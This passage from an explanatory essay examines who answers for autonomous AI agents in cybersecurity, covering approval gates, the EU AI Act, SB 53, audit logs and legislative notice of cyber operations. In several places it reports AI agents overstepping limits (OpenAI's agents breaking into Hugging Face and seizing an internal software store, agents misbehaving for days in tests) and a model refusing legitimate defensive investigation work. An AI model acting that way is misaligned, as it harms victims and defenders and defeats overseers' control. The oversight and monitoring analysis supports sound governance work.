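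*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers an even harder case, in which an agent earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. The paper suggests borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. A court could similarly take the agent's money or shut it down.

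This changes premise 4 in practice, since a victim can then sue the agent, whether or not it can deserve blame. But a court can sell a ship because it is worth something and sits in a harbour, whereas the agent might have no money left or be running on servers in a country that ignores the court's order.

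## Which rules and records would keep people answerable?

A duty to supervise an agent works only on people willing to obey it. GTG-1002's operators had approval gates and used them to approve break-ins. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) calls human approval a safety measure rather than a security measure, because it helps well-meaning operators avoid accidents but doesn't stop a criminal from approving an attack.

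Governments can reach criminals only through other people, such as the developers who can close their accounts, the companies that rent them servers, and the police.

These indirect controls can also hinder defenders. Happe and colleagues recount that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the Claude model it wanted to use refused the work because of its safeguards against hacking. The company switched to an open-weight model. Stricter safeguards would block more defenders, while criminals could also download open-weight models.

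### What do existing rules require of a person?

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed duty. Article 14 requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that Article 14 doesn't require a person to be present, only to be able to override the system, so on-the-loop supervision can satisfy it.

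It is harder to say how anyone would satisfy Article 14 with an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls the article naive for assuming that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets the article as requiring a separate decision about how much oversight each case needs, and finds that no existing enforcement software makes that decision while an agent runs. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that deployers may also have to plan their oversight before a run, because reacting to an agent's behaviour isn't enough. Planning ahead suits the freight company's engineer, who can't read 2,000 log entries as they appear but can decide beforehand which machines the agent may access.

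The bigger problem is that the Act may not apply to cyber agents. Its high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already in use by December 2027 are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

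According to Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would also exclude systems intended only for cybersecurity from the critical-infrastructure category. An agent that shuts a valve when water pressure becomes dangerous could therefore count as high-risk, while one that defends the waterworks' computers might not, even if it could cut off the water supply by mistake.

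The Act also excludes military and national security uses, AI made solely for scientific research, and some testing before a product reaches the market. Happe and colleagues think it is uncertain how far the research exemptions extend in practice. Article 14 might well not have applied to GTG-1002 or the Hugging Face attack, even if both had happened in Europe in 2028.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit what an agent can access, divide responsibility among named roles, and require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. It also recommends checking whether that approval remains effective. The framework fits agents better than Article 14 does, but it is voluntary.

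American state laws focus on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, but only if an incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. Nothing published about the Hugging Face attack suggests harm on that scale. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but doesn't require anyone to supervise the AI.

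OpenAI has added monitoring since the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. How useful these evaluators are will depend largely on what they are allowed to ask. The outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack, for example, had agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

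| Rule or promise | What it requires of a person | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A trained overseer must be able to override and stop the system | Binding, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Singapore's framework | Staff have defined responsibilities and approve important steps | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | No named overseer; the company must report incidents | Binding |
| Companies' promises | Outside evaluators get access; no named person answers for a run | Voluntary |

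### Where should the approval gates go?

None of these rules determines which of an agent's 2,000 actions should wait for a person. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes deciding this for each type of action by considering five things:

- how much harm a mistake would do
- whether someone could undo it, and how quickly
- whether a competent person has time to review it
- whether an independent check exists
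- whether an attacker could manipulate what the agent sees.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important, because an error that someone can undo is only a setback. In the freight company's test, the method lets the agent look for flaws in an isolated copy of the software unsupervised. With the engineer on the loop, it can attack a copy of the payroll server that is cut off from the internet. She has to approve the live server as a target before the agent scans or attacks it. Only a more senior person, whom Ghanem calls the accountable owner, can change the limits.

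The accountable owner accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome even when the agent runs unsupervised. Ghanem wants this person to be independent of the team that builds or runs the models. OpenAI could have required such a person to decide whether to restart the hacking tests on 7 July.

Approval takes time, which can help an attacker. If an intruder is copying 2 gigabytes a minute from the freight company and a manager takes 15 minutes to approve disconnecting the server, the intruder gets another 30 gigabytes. Ghanem would approve a class of reversible actions in advance. The defending agent could then disconnect the server immediately and reconnect it after 15 minutes unless a person extended the block. A false alarm would interrupt service for 15 minutes. Ghanem would not give the agent the power to take irreversible actions, even urgent ones. That will sometimes let an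 attacker succeed, but it also prevents the defender's own software from causing irreversible damage.

People may still approve requests by reflex. Having fewer approval gates helps, and Ghanem also wants reviewers to form a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. He cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design reduced over-reliance on AI.

Another AI can do some of the checking, but two models may miss the same things. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

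ρ = share of the agent's own errors that the checker misses ÷ share of independently planted errors that it misses

If the checker misses 30 per cent of the agent's errors but only 10 per cent of the planted ones, ρ is 3, and its approval is much less reliable than its score on the planted errors suggests. Using another company's model doesn't guarantee independence, because both companies may have trained their models on much the same public data.

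### A worked case: limits for a defending agent

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) applies similar ideas to agents that defend networks. It borrows the term "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car may drive itself. The deployer specifies which systems the agent may touch, when it may act, what data may be involved and which responses it may use.

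In one example, an agent may isolate test machines during normal supervised operation, but two people must approve similar action against important accounts or services that customers use. The agent may never cancel every login in the organisation at once. The limits can widen temporarily in an emergency, for instance if there are strong signs of ransomware and the system has recently passed a security check.

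The agent's authority also has levels. At the lowest, it only proposes actions, and at the next, it takes actions that someone can reverse within a set time. Above that, it can take high-impact actions that people authorise beforehand and must review afterwards. A person can halt the agent through at least two independent channels, and halting it also reduces its access, so an attacker can't use whatever it leaves running.

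Kang and colleagues test the scheme on two imagined accidents. In the first, staff are moving files on an important server with permission. An agent sees the files being renamed in bulk, mistakes this for ransomware and disconnects the server. The logs are complete, people could have overridden the agent in time and the recovery plan works. Most of the responsibility falls on the deployer because it had not told the agent about the scheduled move.

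In the second case, clocks drift during maintenance, so employees' one-time login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack and locks out the whole organisation. It alerts people only afterwards, so the arrangement fails on human oversight as well as on limits.

They also propose a score for how strongly the evidence points to the deployer:

score = α × (action outside the limits) + β × (1 − chance of a timely override) + γ × (safeguard failure)

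The first and last terms are 1 for yes and 0 for no. If all three weights are 1 and the chance of a timely override was 90 per cent in the first accident, it scores 1 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.1. If the chance was 20 per cent in the second accident, the first two terms alone add up to 1.8. Kang and colleagues don't intend the score to set damages, and each organisation or regulator would have to choose the weights.

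The first accident exposes a weakness in the scheme. The agent also freezes an account that software uses to log in, which Kang and colleagues elsewhere give as an example of a high-impact action. But they audit the accident under the easier rules for reversible actions, and it passes on human oversight. Under the stricter rules, the freeze would arguably have needed approval from two people. A deployer with a reason to avoid delays could deliberately do the same, so somebody independent should check how deployers classify actions.

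The main test of oversight also measures how quickly people can override the agent. A person who approves every action within two seconds is fast, but might never notice one that needs overriding.

### What should an approval record contain?

A log entry that reads "approved, 14:03" shows who clicked but not what that person knew. A useful record would preserve the summary the engineer saw, anything that summary left out, the exact command, and the versions of the model and its instructions. The versions matter because, as Happe and colleagues point out, someone can replace a tool's model with a more capable one that gets around safeguards its maker thought adequate.

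The record should also protect the supervisor from becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures she had little power to prevent. It therefore needs to show how many agents her manager assigned her, how many requests she received an hour, and whether anyone rejected her request for more time. If the company records only her clicks, the evidence will implicate only her, even if the people who designed her job share the blame.

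Investigators also need to know that nobody has rewritten the log. Software can calculate a short fingerprint of each entry, called a hash, and include it in the next entry. If someone alters entry 800, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 801. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the later fingerprints, so the company should regularly send the latest one to an outsider. For high-impact systems, Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way channel that carries records out of the agent's reach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had taken over a store of software inside OpenAI, so a log on an ordinary internal server might not have been safe from them.

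Complete logs create a privacy risk because the freight company's logs could contain drivers' bank details and working passwords. The company can encrypt this material separately and keep only its fingerprint in the main log. Destroying the encryption key later makes the material unreadable without breaking the chain of fingerprints. It also destroys evidence of what the engineer saw, so the company has to keep the key long enough for somebody to discover an accident. Anthropic's first break-in, for example, went unnoticed for about three months.

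### Should legislatures hear within 72 hours?

Governments keep their own records of military cyber operations, but legislatures may never see them. Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber operation. The duty would cover offensive systems that can attack without real-time approval and might affect civilian infrastructure, but not purely defensive systems.

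The notice would confirm that the government had identified internally who deployed the system and who was in command, and that someone had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also describe the targets and foreseeable side effects. The committee could question the reviewers in private and publish a redacted summary. Malik and colleagues expect officials to find it harder to keep up a false story under questioning than to write a misleading notice, but they know of no direct test of this.

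They find that in at most one of the six democracies could oversight bodies lawfully receive such a notice today. The US congressional intelligence committees could receive one about covert action. The British committee can examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is no longer under way. Australia's committee can't review particular operations at all. France's can't see current operations or the government's instructions for them. Germany's oversees the intelligence agencies but not the armed forces' cyber units, and India's has no legal right to classified briefings.

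Malik and colleagues recommend starting from Canada's law, which lets a minister block the review of a current operation but requires the minister to give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends. They would add a rule that the committee receive the authorisation record at the start.

They understate what American law already requires by contrasting the 48-hour notice for missions to kill or capture particular people with quarterly briefings on military cyber operations. Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code also requires written notice to the congressional defence committees within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. Such operations include attacks on countries with which the United States isn't in publicly acknowledged hostilities if, for example, the risk of side effects or political retaliation is at least medium. Section 396 sets the same deadline after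 the military uses an approved cyber capability as a weapon. Both sections exempt covert action, which has its own rules.

For a fast operation, the existing deadline can be earlier than the proposed one. If a commander authorises an attack at noon on Monday and it ends that evening, section 395 requires notice by Wednesday evening, while the proposal would allow until noon on Thursday. The proposal would help more with an operation that waits months to start or runs for months, because the present deadline counts from the operation, not its authorisation. Preparatory work may be another gap. Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 wouldn't change the oversight of some cyber operations that prepare for a conventional attack, though Congress has since rewritten the section's definition of a sensitive operation.

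A notice after 72 hours puts a dated record outside the executive's control, though it can't stop an attack that takes 13 hours and doesn't give the committee a veto. A government could weaken that record by authorising agents once to attack "hostile infrastructure" and treating a year of attacks as one operation. To prevent this, each authorisation should have an expiry date and a list of targets, with a new notice when either changes. The duty to notify should also begin with the authorisation because, as Malik and colleagues recognise, an executive could avoid a duty triggered by an internal finding by never completing the finding.

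### Is there evidence that any of these measures works?

The evidence is strongest for technical limits and automated checks, though it is still thin. Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. This supports replacing most routine approvals with software, but Anthropic was testing its own product.

The 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, shows the benefit of letting agents work alone in a controlled setting. The rules banned human help, and the finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, according to Ghanem. The contest didn't test whether the setting would have contained systems that tried to leave it.

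Accidents provide some evidence that backups and alarms help. Ghanem describes a platform that recovered from a saved snapshot after an agent took an action it couldn't undo. The AI Security Institute stopped its tests within an hour of an alert, although the agents had already been misbehaving for days.

The legal duties are almost untested. The EU's high-risk rules haven't yet applied to anyone, and no legislature has tried the 72-hour notice. Kang and colleagues assumed their audit results to illustrate the method, rather than measuring them in a working security team.

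Deployers could collect better evidence themselves with unannounced drills. The freight company could have its agent make a harmless connection to a machine outside the agreed list, then measure how long the engineer takes to notice, understand and stop it. Running the drill with one agent and then with ten would show how much a heavier workload affects her supervision.
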